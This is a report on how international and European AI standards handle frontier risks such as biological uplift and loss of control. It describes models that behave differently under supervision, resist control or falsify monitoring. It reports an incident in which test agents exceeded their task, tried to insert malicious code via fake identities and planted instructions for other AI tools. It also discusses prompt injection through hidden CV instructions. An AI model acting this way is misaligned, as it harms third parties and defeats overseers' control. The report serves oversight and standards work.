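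The auditor could object that the process was not valid if the assessment ignored biology, or that the staff were not competent if nobody involved understood it. The AI policy must also include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, so a developer that planned to break the law would have trouble getting a certificate. A company could therefore get a certificate while accepting any risk that the law permits, but only if it assessed the risk competently and recorded its decision.

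Annex A of the standard does not change this. It lists 38 controls, on subjects from data quality to relations with suppliers, and none mentions weapons, cyberattacks by AI or dangerous capabilities. Three of them are relevant to the biological risk:

- The organisation assesses and documents the potential societal impacts of its systems.
- It defines measures for verifying and validating a system, and criteria for using them.
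- It documents a deployment plan and ensures that "appropriate requirements" are met before deployment.

In each case the company writes the criteria or requirements that it must meet. If a system fails its evaluation criteria, the guidance in Annex B advises the company to "reconsider or manage the deficiencies", but does not tell it to hold back the release.

A company can also leave out controls, since Annex A states that not all of them are required. One permitted justification is that the company's risk assessment showed a control to be unnecessary. An assessment that underestimates the biological risk can therefore justify dropping the controls that might have exposed the mistake. An auditor might notice this, but would need to know enough biology to dispute the original estimate.

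The harms used as examples in Annex B include unfair loan refusals, election deepfakes, bias in criminal justice and accidents with self-driving cars. The guidance does tell organisations to analyse how people might misuse their systems, and one list of societal impacts includes national security. On loss of control, Annex B mentions controllability as a consideration in development and suggests telling users how and when to override a system, but it does not cover systems that resist being overridden.

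### A proposal on generative AI

China's national standards body, SAC, identified some of these gaps in April 2024. Its proposal, ISO's *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), named an engineer with an Alibaba address as project leader. SAC pointed out that ISO/IEC 23894 has no objectives or risk sources specific to generative AI, and that ISO/IEC 42001 has no controls for the risks of generative AI. Among other new dangers, SAC warned that easy access to knowledge could help malicious users cause harm without specialised training. Its examples were malware and knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

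ISO's outline of the same title went further. One of its objectives was "No catastrophic threat to human, society and environment by generated knowledge", which included considering whether a system makes CBRN information easier to obtain. Another was to avoid "uncontrollable model autonomy", with two examples. In deceptive reward hacking, a model learns to behave differently under human supervision to earn higher rewards. In auto-induced distributional shift, a model changes the inputs it will later receive and uses this ability for undesirable ends.

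This is much closer to the concerns of AI safety researchers than anything in ISO/IEC 42001, but the outline is rough. It puts weapons information under the same objective as obscene content and emotional attachment to chatbots, and the clauses on risk analysis, treatment and controls have headings but no text. It also calls for generated content to align with "mainstream social values", which other countries might well dispute. On the five levels of coverage, it names and begins to describe biological risk and loss of control, but it contains no usable process or test.

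ISO/IEC opened a ballot on 30 October 2024 for a Technical Specification with this title, numbered TS 25568. The German record of the ISO/IEC project gives a starting date of 12 February 2025. According to ISO/IEC records, the project entered the preparatory stage in July 2025, so it must have won the two-thirds vote that a new project needs. By June 2026 ISO listed it at the start of the committee stage, which the proposal had scheduled for August 2025, and BSI still listed it as a project that August.

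Countries in SC 42 agreed to start a project whose founding documents named CBRN knowledge and uncontrollable autonomy as risks. It is less clear whether they can agree on what to say about them. The current draft is not public, and the committee could have removed these catastrophic risks or reduced them to a sentence. The published scope mentions only "risks in generative AI systems", so it doesn't show whether they are still covered.

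### General standards and sector standards

One objection to the general standards is that a company can follow all of them and learn nothing about how dangerous its model is. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares international standards with developers' own frameworks and makes a milder criticism, that the standards often remain abstract. The grades below support this.

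| Document | Type | Biological uplift | Loss of control | What an outsider can certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 | Guidance | Not named | Not named | Nothing |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance | No level; advises a general process | No level; advises a general process | Nothing |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements | Level 3, through foreseeable misuse in general | Level 1, through controllability and overrides | The management system |
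| ISO/IEC 42005 | Guidance | No level; general advice on impacts | No level; general advice on impacts | Nothing |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Requirements for certifiers | None | None | Supports certificates for ISO/IEC 42001 |
| TS 25568 (2024 outline) | Early draft guidance | Level 1 | Level 1, with examples | Nothing |

ISO/IEC 42001 reaches level five only for the management system. No document in the table reaches level four for either risk.

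Defenders of these standards can reply that ISO 31000 has to work for every organisation in the world, so it cannot contain tests for particular subjects such as pathogens or bridges. More specific standards are supposed to fill in those details. In line with this, an annex to ISO/IEC 42001 recommends combining it with standards for particular sectors, such as food safety and medical devices.

Medical devices are an example of how the arrangement can work. Their risk management standard, ISO 14971, has the same basic steps as ISO 31000 but uses the Guide 51 definition of risk. It requires manufacturers to identify each device's hazards, estimate the risks, and reduce them first through safer design, then through protective measures, and last through warnings. Manufacturers must also weigh the remaining risk against the medical benefit and keep collecting information after the device is on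 sale.

ISO 14971 does not say how much risk is acceptable. Medical device manufacturers set their own criteria, as they would under ISO/IEC 42001. The firm limits come from other documents, such as IEC 60601-1, which caps the electric current that may leak from a device into a patient, and from regulators, who can keep a device off the market. The safety of a pacemaker therefore depends on a general process, a sector standard, product tests and a regulator. ISO 31000 describes only a general process, so it is somewhat unfair to criticise it for lacking a threshold.

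The reply is a convincing account of how the system is supposed to work, but most of that system is missing for frontier AI. SC 42 has published the general process, and TS 25568 may become something like a sector standard, though as guidance it would be weaker than ISO 14971. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes the European quality and risk standards that JTC 21 is drafting, but these are for high-risk systems rather than general-purpose models. No formal standard yet sets a limit for biological uplift the way IEC 60601-1 sets limits for medical electrical equipment.

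It is also unclear which sector would write one. ISO/IEC 42001 lists sectors where people use AI, such as health, finance, transport and energy, and a general-purpose model is sold into all of them. A hospital could properly apply medical standards to the hypothetical model, and a bank could properly apply financial ones, without anyone considering what a private customer might do with it in a home laboratory. Only the developer is in a position to assess that risk for every customer, and the list does not include the development of general-purpose models as a sector.

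## Technical standards on human control, fail-safe design and testing

Management standards leave developers to decide which safeguards their products need. Engineering standards can be more specific about how a product should behave, and a few AI standards of this kind cover keeping a system under human control. They draw on control engineering, functional safety and software testing, all fields in which engineers decide in advance what a machine should do and then check that it does.

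### Controllability in TS 8200

The formal text that comes closest to addressing loss of control is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200, 2024). It is a 34-page Technical Specification for organisations that develop or use AI. ISO/IEC began the project in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. According to its introduction, the document is mainly guidance, but one clause contains requirements.

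In TS 8200, control means monitoring a system's output, comparing it with the expected output, and correcting any difference. This definition fits a thermostat, whose owner has chosen a temperature, better than it fits an AI agent. Someone who asks an agent to repair a program usually can't say in advance which commands it should run, so they have only a rough expected output to compare with.

The controller is an authorised human "or another external agent", which may itself use machine learning, so an AI that monitors another AI qualifies. Developers who run thousands of agents have little alternative to using AI monitors, since people cannot read every log, but the monitors then need controllers too.

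Controllers act through control points, which are parts of the system's interface such as a switch or a software function. The hypothetical agent from the earlier sections, which runs code, sends messages and places orders, might have control points such as a button that ends the session and a setting that cuts off its email.

In a transfer of control, one controller releases the control points and another takes them over, for example when an automatic monitor detects a strange order and hands the agent to a member of staff. TS 8200 advises designers to keep the time, energy and complexity of a transfer within reasonable limits and to reduce uncertainty on both sides. Time matters a great deal with fast software, because an agent that issues ten commands a second will issue another 600 while a person spends a minute reading its log.

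A system is controllable if it meets two conditions. It can show its state to a controller, and it can accept and carry out the controller's instructions. To achieve this, ISO/IEC expects designers to work roughly as follows:

1. Identify the states the system can be in, and sort them, for instance into safe and unsafe.
2. Make each state observable to qualified people, through logs or similar means, and long enough to test.
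3. Choose the target states that the system must be able to reach, and define the operations that lead to them.
4. Plan for transitions that fail and for side effects that nobody can reverse.
5. Verify and validate the control functions, and document the results.

TS 8200 also separates safety from correct operation. In its example, a lending system that wrongly blocks a loan has failed to do its job but has not become unsafe. A system can also operate as specified while in an unsafe state. Biological uplift is such a case, because a model can work as specified while helping someone develop a biological weapon.

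### Functional safety

Functional safety is the part of engineering that deals with devices meant to prevent accidents. An industrial press, for example, may have a light curtain that stops the press when a hand reaches in. The light curtain performs a safety function, which standards define as a function that achieves or maintains a safe state "in respect of a specific hazardous event". The main standard is IEC 61508, and many industries have their own versions.

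The ISO/IEC Technical Report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers AI inside a safety function, AI used to design safety functions, and conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment.

The last of these is the most relevant to frontier AI. Suppose the agent can order DNA from a laboratory supplier. Its developer could put a simple filter between the two to block any sequence on a list of dangerous ones. The filter works whether the agent is obedient, confused or deceptive, but it protects only against the hazard its designers had in mind. An agent that bought an unlisted sequence, or persuaded a person to place the order, would get past it.

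Functional safety also has a strict method for setting how reliable a safeguard must be. Suppose the agent attempts a dangerous order once a year and society will tolerate one such order getting through every 10,000 years. The filter may then fail on at most one attempt in 10,000, which is the boundary between the two strictest levels in IEC 61508. If engineers relied on test results alone, the filter would have to block about 30,000 attempts in a row to show this with 95% confidence, because the number of trials required is roughly three divided by the failure rate.

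That calculation is valid only if future attempts resemble the tests, which holds reasonably well for valves but not for a model that searches for gaps in a filter. TR 5469 describes a related problem with systems that keep learning, whose behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested. It also acknowledges that engineers struggle to show that machine learning models meet functional safety requirements when there is no scientific account of the underlying behaviour.

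TR 5469 covers only part of what a frontier developer would do. IEC 61508, like the medical device standard ISO 14971, ranks safer design first, then protective devices, then warnings, and TR 5469 provides methods only for protective devices. It provides none for inherently safe design, which for a frontier model might mean removing dangerous material from the training data or training the model to behave well. TR 5469 defines harm as injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment, so a biological attack counts, but large-scale manipulation mostly would not.

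A three-part series, TS 22440, will extend this work with requirements, guidance and worked examples. ISO/IEC has assigned it to a joint group of SC 42 and the IEC subcommittee responsible for functional safety. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the project record from the German standards body DIN, engineers should use the first part together with existing functional safety standards. By June 2026, ISO had listed all three parts as committee drafts. The first part could turn some of TR 5469's advice into requirements, but it still covers safety functions for equipment, and nothing in the published scopes extends it to the general behaviour of a frontier model.

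### IEEE 7009 on fail-safe design

A fail-safe device moves to its least harmful state when something breaks. In many trains, for example, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a leak applies them. IEEE 7009, published in 2024, applies this idea to autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. When IEEE started the project in 2017, it asked for procedures to measure, test and certify how well a system fails safely, on a scale from weak to strong. This goal is more ambitious than that of TS 8200, because a scale lets outsiders compare two systems.

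The least harmful condition is harder to identify for a software agent than for a train. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records might leave doctors without access to either copy. A designer can handle this by having the agent save its work regularly and return to the last saved point when it is stopped. A more serious difficulty is that fail-safe mechanisms need a sign of failure, such as lost pressure or a missing signal, and an agent that competently does something its operator never wanted may not give one.

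### Four assumptions

These texts are much more useful for a delivery robot than for a frontier model, because they depend on assumptions that a frontier model may not satisfy.

TS 8200's method begins with a list of the system's possible states. ISO/IEC concedes that this list may be incomplete for deep learning, because designers cannot fully determine a model's outputs in advance and "unidentified states can always exist". The document also classes uncertain states as unsafe. On a strict reading, designers could never show that a system built on deep learning will stay in safe states. A more practical reading is that they should limit what the system can do while its state is unclear.

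TS 8200 allows for the possibility that a stop function will fail, since it recommends testing control functions and has a term for a system that no longer responds. When a transition between states fails, the system can return to its original state, try again, or stay where it was. These options make sense for a car that fails to reach a higher speed, but much less sense for an agent that fails to stop. Control points also belong to a particular system's interface, so they cannot be used to control a copy running elsewhere.

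TS 8200 does not explicitly address a system that resists control. Its "out of control state" covers only a system that cannot receive or carry out instructions. A model that can carry out an instruction but doesn't is outside that definition, although it may still be in an unsafe state. The listed causes are communication interruption, "system defection", resource limitation and security. "Defection" suggests betrayal, which would be unusual in a standard, but the document doesn't define the word and it may be a mistake for "defect". The list is not exhaustive, so a reader can add resistance to it.

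A system that resists control could also distort what its controller observes. TS 8200 gives three ways to observe a system: asking it for values, receiving signals from it, and watching its physical behaviour. A deceptive model might be able to falsify the first two. Watching it from outside is safer, which for a software agent means recording its network traffic and its actions on other machines.

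Functional safety assumes that someone has identified the hazard, because each safety function guards against a specific event. It depends much less on the AI's cooperation, because a conventional safeguard does not need the AI's permission to act. TR 5469 also describes separating AI from a safety function with a "sandbox", an isolated computing environment. This separation can limit harms that nobody predicted, if the agent has no other route to the outside world.

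The control standards still have some use for frontier AI. Most agents that cause trouble will probably not be deliberately working against anyone, and a developer that followed TS 8200 would at least know how to stop them. But the four assumptions become less reliable as models become more capable, and none of these documents specifies a level of capability at which designers should abandon them.

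### Other IEEE standards

IEEE has published a family of standards on ethics and autonomous systems, numbered from 7000 up. IEEE 7000, published in 2021, describes how to identify the values of people affected by a system and turn them into design requirements. A team could use it to arrive at a requirement such as "the model must not help anyone build a weapon", but the process doesn't guarantee that result.

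IEEE 7001, also from 2021, is more concrete and sets measurable levels of transparency for different groups, including users, safety certifiers and accident investigators. An investigator, for instance, may need a record of what the system did before an accident. Such records would help after a loss of control but would not prevent one. Other standards in the family deal with privacy, algorithmic bias, employee data, wellbeing and systems that imitate empathy, which have little bearing on catastrophic risk.

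P3395, on safeguards, controls and preventive techniques for AI models, has the most relevant title of the IEEE projects. The "P" marks a project that has not become a standard. The project's focus on models is promising because most of the documents above concern whole systems, but it adds no coverage until IEEE publishes the text.

### Testing against a specification

ISO/IEC 42119 is the main series on testing AI. It builds on ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, a general software testing series that sets out how to plan tests, prepare the test environment, run the tests and record the results.

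ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) provides the overview and was the only part ISO and IEC had published by June 2026. It follows a risk-based approach, in which testers identify what could go wrong and choose tests accordingly. The final draft that ISO/IEC sent out for a vote covers tests of data quality and AI models, and measures of how much of a system the tests exercise. One annex contains an example risk assessment.

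Three other parts were still in preparation:

- Part 3, on verification and validation, was at its final ballot stage. ISO listed it with the suffix ".2", which indicates a second version of the draft at that stage.
- Part 7 is about red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* offers guidance on risks, objectives, attack methods and planning. It entered the preparatory stage in April 2025 and was still there more than a year later.
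- Part 8 is about assessing systems that take text prompts and produce text. Its scope in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* includes requirements as well as guidance, and treats safety as part of quality.

Part 8 is the most promising for frontier AI. According to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026), Part 8's editor is James Gealy of SaferAI, a French non-profit that models AI risks, and he also leads a preliminary SC 42 project on the safety of AI models, systems and applications. But Part 8 builds on Part 7 and on ISO/IEC 23282, a standard for evaluating language processing, and neither was finished by June 2026. Its restriction to text is also a limitation, because a test of the hypothetical agent's written answers could miss what it does when it runs code and places orders.

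### Testing for abilities nobody specified

Software testing usually starts from a statement of what the software should do. Suppose a developer specifies that its model must refuse at least 99% of 1,000 listed questions about biological weapons. A tester asks all of them, counts 993 refusals and records a pass.

A test for a dangerous ability can't start from a specification, because no developer specifies that its model should help people grow pathogens. The tester has to think of the ability, design tasks that reveal it, and find people who can judge the answers. The tester may also have to switch off the model's refusals, which can hide what it knows, and supply the tools a determined attacker would use. If the model still fails, it may lack the ability, or the tester may have used it badly. A poor score therefore shows only what the model achieved under those conditions.

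These tests also lack an agreed pass mark. *ISO/IEC standardization of AI*, a summary by the Norwegian research centre NorwAI, describes the "test oracle problem" from an earlier ISO report on AI testing, in which testers find it hard to determine the expected result and therefore whether a test has passed. In tests for dangerous abilities, the result is sometimes obvious, such as whether a model managed to break into a computer. It is harder to decide how many successes, on which tasks, make the model too dangerous to release.

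The risk-based approach in Part 2 leaves room for such tests if a team lists biological uplift among its risks. But as with ISO/IEC 23894, a team that omits it can follow the whole process without checking for it. Government institutes publish more detailed guidance on evaluating dangerous capabilities, but it is not a formal standard.

ISO/IEC 27090 covers security threats to AI systems and is the responsibility of SC 27, a separate joint committee that handles information security standards. The draft that national bodies voted on in 2025 gives organisations guidance on attacks such as corrupting a model's training data, stealing the model, or misleading it with crafted inputs. These threats matter for catastrophic risk because a thief who steals a dangerous model can remove its safeguards. However, the guidance covers attacks on AI systems, not attacks that an AI system carries out on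 its own initiative.

| Document | Status | Loss of control | Dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS 8200 | Published 2024 | Level 3 for ordinary failures; level 1 at most for resistance | None |
| TR 5469 | Published 2024 | Level 1, through automation and control | None |
| TS 22440 | Committee drafts | Possibly level 3, for failures of safety functions | None in the scope |
| IEEE 7009 | Published 2024 | Level 3 for failures | None |
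| IEEE 7000 and 7001 | Published 2021 | No level; general design process and transparency | None |
| IEEE P3395 | Project | No published text | No published text |
| TS 42119-2 | Published 2025 | No level; general test process | No level; general test process |
| TS 42119-7 and -8 | Early drafts | No published text | No published text |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Draft in 2025 | No level; guidance on outside attacks | None |

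### The AISI incident

An incident in July 2026 shows how these documents might work in practice. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, was measuring how well AI agents could attack a simulated computer network. Some of the agents acted against real people and organisations instead, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), released in August.

AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the task. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

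Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about 21%, included actions outside the task. If that were the true rate and the runs were independent, a tester who ran Mythos 5 only five times would have had a 31% chance of seeing no such actions. The runs were not fully independent, because some agents found and used material that earlier ones had left online, so the 31% is only illustrative, but a short test could easily miss such behaviour.

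AISI attributes the actions to several causes. The agents were persistent, and the task was hard. Mistakes in some prompts made the task appear impossible to solve as intended, though agents sometimes overstepped even with correct instructions. Nobody had told them not to deceive people or use the internet in this way. AISI could not establish when the agents understood that they were acting on the real world. The public account is largely AISI's own, and the government did not make the institute's staff available to Scientific American. AISI says it plans to arrange an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

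No formal standard was written for this situation, but several contain relevant provisions.

| Part of the incident | Closest provision | Likely contribution |
|---|---|---|
| AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert | TS 8200 on accepting control instructions | Little, since this part worked |
| General network monitoring raised the alert after up to three days | TS 8200 on observing system states | A plan for what to watch during the test |
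| The agents had open internet access | TR 5469 on separation | A reason to restrict access, by analogy |
| Some prompts were wrong | Software testing processes in TS 42119-2 | A review that might have found the errors |
| An agent tried to deceive real people | None specific | None |
| An agent planted instructions for other AI tools | ISO/IEC 27090 on misleading inputs | Advice for the owners of those tools |

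The agents were never in an "out of control state" as TS 8200 defines it. AISI was able to stop them, and it reports that none tried to break out of the sandbox. The control functions worked, but the activity lasted from 25 to 28 July because nobody was watching closely enough to notice it and use them sooner.

The clauses on safe states would have helped less. AISI would have had to identify "contacting a member of the public" as an unsafe state beforehand, and it says it did not anticipate the agents using their internet access against real people. A fail-safe mechanism of the kind in IEEE 7009 would have had the same problem, because no component had broken and the agents were still working on the task. The attempted deception might not have counted as a hazard under functional safety unless the malicious code could have damaged property or injured someone.

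The testing standards mainly concern the quality of the test. They help testers find out whether a system does what it should, and someone following them would have had good reason to check the prompts. Protecting people outside the test from the system is a separate problem, and it matters more for dangerous capabilities than for ordinary software because testers deliberately remove safeguards to see what the model can do. Rules on this would fit naturally in Part 7, and SC 42 still has time to include them.

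AISI has announced tighter control of internet access, monitoring that can block actions during a test, and checks that agents can solve each task as intended. All three fit within existing engineering standards. AISI also wants test designers to assume that a capable model may try to go beyond its task, and to limit in advance what the model could do if it did. TS 8200 could accommodate this with a small amendment that adds deliberate non-compliance to its causes of an out of control state and covers systems that will not obey as well as those that cannot.

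## European standards for the AI Act

Companies can ignore TS 8200 or IEEE 7009 unless a contract or a regulator requires them to comply. The harmonised standards for the AI Act carry more weight because of the presumption of conformity, but so far they cover only high-risk AI systems, such as tools for hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

### From request to presumption of conformity

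A harmonised standard starts with a standardisation request, in which the Commission lists the legal requirements it wants covered. CEN and CENELEC can decline a request, but they accepted the first one on AI, M/593, in 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. In June 2025 the Commission replaced it with M/613 to match the Act's final text. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) formally repeals M/593 but keeps its scope, and CEN and CENELEC call M/613 an amendment.

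JTC 21 then writes the draft. According to the European Commission, its officials attend JTC 21 meetings as "European Counsellors", who do not draft but can warn early if a text departs from the law. National standards bodies put the draft out for comment and vote on it, a stage called the enquiry, and normally vote again on the final text. The presumption of conformity begins only after the Commission has assessed the published text and cited it in the Official Journal.

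EN 18286, on quality management, is the first AI Act standard to go through enquiry, adoption and citation. Adam Leon Smith describes the enquiry in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, and Digital Policy Alert records the adoption and citation in *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

| Step | EN 18286 |
|---|---|
| First request | May 2023 |
| Committee draft | More than 1,100 comments by September 2025 |
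| Enquiry | 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 |
| Approval by formal vote | June 2026 |
| Adoption | 12 July 2026 |
| Citation in the Official Journal | 14 October 2026 |

The whole process took almost three years and five months. The presumption applies only to the legal requirements that a standard covers, so M/613 requires each standard to include an "Annex Z" that matches its clauses to the Act and lists what the standard leaves out. If a standard and the Act define a term differently, the Act's definition prevails.

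### The ten subjects

M/613 asks for standards on ten subjects, each tied to an article on high-risk systems.

| Subject | Article of the Act | JTC 21's main text |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 |
| Datasets | 10 | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 |
| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-1 |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-1 |
| Accuracy | 15 | prEN 18229-2 |
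| Robustness | 15 | prEN 18229-2 |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 |
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | A separate framework |

The prefix "pr" marks a draft standard. M/613, the request to CEN and CENELEC, does not cover Articles 53 and 55, which set out the duties of companies that develop general-purpose models. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A standard for Article 55 could directly address dangerous capabilities.

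Article 40 of the AI Act extends the presumption of conformity to general-purpose models that meet harmonised standards, and requires the Commission to request such standards "as applicable". Articles 53 and 55 let developers rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard is published, so the legislators apparently expected the code to be temporary.

The Commission had made no such request by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated briefing. In July 2025 an expert forum endorsed a recommendation for the EU's 2026 standardisation programme, which is the closest thing to an announcement. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps produce for JTC 21, reports that the programme's AI work includes general-purpose AI. The newsletter gives no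 date or subject for a request.

The Commission never asked JTC 21 to write a frontier standard, and this history does not suggest that JTC 21 tried to write one and failed to agree. JTC 21 could have started a voluntary project without a request, as it has on the environmental impact of AI and the skills of AI ethicists, but it gives priority to the texts the Commission has asked for. Those texts were late, which left little room for other work.

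### What EN 18286 requires

A quality management system is the set of procedures a company uses to make sure its products meet requirements. Smith points out that "quality" in EN 18286 means compliance. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes a framework for governance, life-cycle control and documentation, and links it to Article 17 of the Act.

Article 17 requires the provider of a high-risk system, meaning the company that puts it on the market under its own name, to have written procedures for:

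- complying with the Act, including when the system changes
- designing, testing and validating the system
- managing data and risks
- monitoring the system after sale and reporting serious incidents
- keeping records and dealing with authorities
- assigning responsibility to managers and staff

M/613 requires the quality management standard to cover all of Article 17. The procedures in Article 17 are similar to those in ISO/IEC 42001, but the company cannot choose their purpose, which is compliance with the Act. Neither the article nor the published descriptions of the standard include anything specific to biological uplift or loss of control.

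### What the draft risk management standard requires

The draft in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) follows the product-safety tradition and borrows some of its terms from ISO 14971, the medical device standard. It addresses harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and its scope clause excludes managing risks faced by organisations.

A provider that follows the draft works through these steps:

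1. Set criteria for how much risk is acceptable, and plan the work.
2. Describe the intended purpose, the foreseeable misuse and the characteristics of the system that affect risk.
3. Identify hazards and the scenarios in which they could harm someone, then estimate the probability and severity of the harm.
4. Compare each risk with the criteria.
5. Reduce the risks in a set order of preference, and verify that the measures work.
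6. Judge the remaining risks one by one and then together.
7. Collect information after the product is on sale, and act on it.

The draft also has a chapter on testing, including tests in real-world conditions. Its definition of misuse, taken from the Act, covers interaction with other AI systems, and two notes broaden it to include intentional misuse and misuse by any relevant type of user. These parts of the draft could be useful for frontier AI.

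The draft requires "objective criteria for risk acceptability" but sets no acceptable levels. It reaches level three of the five levels of coverage, as ISO/IEC 42001 does. The provider still chooses its own limit but must justify it in terms of harm to people. Once the Act's high-risk rules apply, an authority can take a non-compliant product off the market.

Another difficulty is the draft's definition of the state of the art, which providers must take into account. The definition covers consolidated findings and accepted good practice, but not necessarily research "still in an experimental stage". Much of the work on detecting deception or dangerous capabilities is at that stage, so a provider could reasonably argue that the standard does not require tests for them.

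### Why JTC 21 wrote its own texts

M/613 permits European standards to build on ISO and IEC texts only where these are compatible with the Act's definitions, objectives and obligations. It also requires the standards to use the Act's definition of risk, which is based on harm. ISO/IEC 23894 uses a different definition, and because it is guidance, it contains no requirements that a provider could meet to gain the presumption of conformity.

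ISO/IEC 42001 was a closer match, but it permits a definition of risk based on harm and does not require one. The European Commission concluded that the standard's goals and definitions did not align with the quality management system in the Act, and asked for a new standard.

European standards bodies have not rejected the ISO texts. CEN had already adopted ISO/IEC 23894 as a voluntary standard, and ETUC reports that JTC 21 voted 21 to none, with five abstentions, to accept a proposal to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 directly. JTC 21 also works with SC 42 on logging, language processing and functional safety. A company may therefore hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its customers and still need EN 18286 for the presumption of conformity.

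### A hiring tool built on a frontier model

Suppose a small software firm builds a recruitment agent on the earlier sections' hypothetical frontier model, which can help novices work towards a biological weapon. The agent reads CVs, ranks applicants, interviews them by chat and sends invitations and rejections. The firm sells the agent to a supermarket chain.

The Act lists recruitment tools as high-risk. Nannini and colleagues, who map nine kinds of agent to the EU laws that apply to them, stress that the Act regulates a hiring tool separately from the general-purpose model it is built on. The model's developer must follow the rules for general-purpose models, while the software firm that makes the tool must follow the high-risk rules. A supermarket that uses the tool is a "deployer" and has a separate, shorter list of duties.

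The firm has to examine known and foreseeable risks from its tool, but Article 9 limits this to risks that the firm can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or by providing technical information. The firm is therefore responsible for the model's hazards only if it can reasonably reduce them in one of these ways.

| Hazard | Does the firm have to examine it? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model ranks similar applicants differently by sex or ethnicity | Yes, as a risk to fundamental rights | Tests with matched CVs |
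| It invents or omits qualifications | Yes | Comparison of summaries with CVs |
| A CV contains hidden instructions to rank its author first | Yes, as deliberate misuse | Simulated attacks |
| The agent contacts people or changes records without authorisation | Yes | A list of its permissions, and its logs |
| An applicant asks the interview chat how to grow a pathogen | Arguably | Tests of the chat's topic filter |
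| Someone gets the same help from the model through another product | No | None needed |
| The model evades monitoring at its developer's offices | No | None needed |

If the firm plants hidden instructions in 300 test CVs and none succeeds, the usual statistical rule lets it be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of similar attacks would work. If the supermarket receives 100,000 applications a year and 1% contain such an attack, up to about ten could still succeed. The draft standard leaves the firm to decide whether ten unfair rankings a year are acceptable. The estimate also holds only for attacks like those the firm tested, and Nannini and colleagues note that recent surveys of attacks on agents came too late for the January 2026 draft of the cybersecurity standard.

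It is less clear whether the firm would consider the pathogen question foreseeable, because few people would ask it in a supermarket's interview chat. A careful firm would restrict the chat to the job anyway, which is easy and would block the question. This restriction would do almost nothing about biological risk in general, because the same person could ask an ordinary chatbot that uses the same model.

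The firm can test the finished tool for most of the hazards it must examine, but it knows much less about the model itself. Article 53 entitles the firm to documentation that gives a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. Annex XII sets the minimum contents, which include intended tasks, acceptable-use policies, architecture, input and output formats, and information on the training data, but not the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. For models with systemic risk, the developer must record evaluations and adversarial tests in separate documentation, which it gives to the EU's AI Office on request.

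Article 25 requires a provider and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The firm could also use this requirement to ask for test results on bias or on resistance to hidden instructions. It would have a weaker case for biological test results, which it hardly needs for a hiring tool. A small customer is unlikely to get much from a large developer beyond the standard terms.

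If the developer replaces the model with a new version, the firm's 300 tests will have been run on a product it no longer sells. An agent's behaviour can also change in use, for example as it accumulates memory. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently satisfy the Act if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. They advise starting with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people, and enforcing limits on its permissions outside the model. For instance, an email filter that the model cannot alter would still work if the model misinterpreted its instructions.

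The study warns that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, could produce agents that evade human oversight. But in a footnote it places systems that change their goals or intended domain of use without external control in "the domain of science fiction". That was too dismissive even in April 2026, and it looked worse three months later, when some of AISI's agents went beyond the simulated network that was their intended domain.

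The high-risk standards can therefore make the hiring tool fairer and its agent easier to control, but they don't cover the model's most dangerous properties, which fall under the rules for the model developer.

### Delays and the state of the drafts

CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025. M/613 moved the deadline to 31 August 2025, less than ten weeks after its adoption, and they missed that too. JTC 21's secretariat seems to have worked to a different date, since its slides in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) give the new deadline as August 2026.

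The secretariat attributed the delay to the technical novelty of the work, the time needed for consensus, and the large number of experts who had never drafted a standard. ETUC counted more than 1,300 comments on the risk management draft alone. JTC 21 also moved the catalogue of risks from that draft into a separate document. Consensus was hard to reach on ordinary high-risk systems, so it might have been harder still on frontier models, though this is speculation.

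In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the standards. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, which would then go to the working groups for information and final comments. If the enquiry vote was positive, CEN and CENELEC would publish the standards without a formal vote. They aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026.

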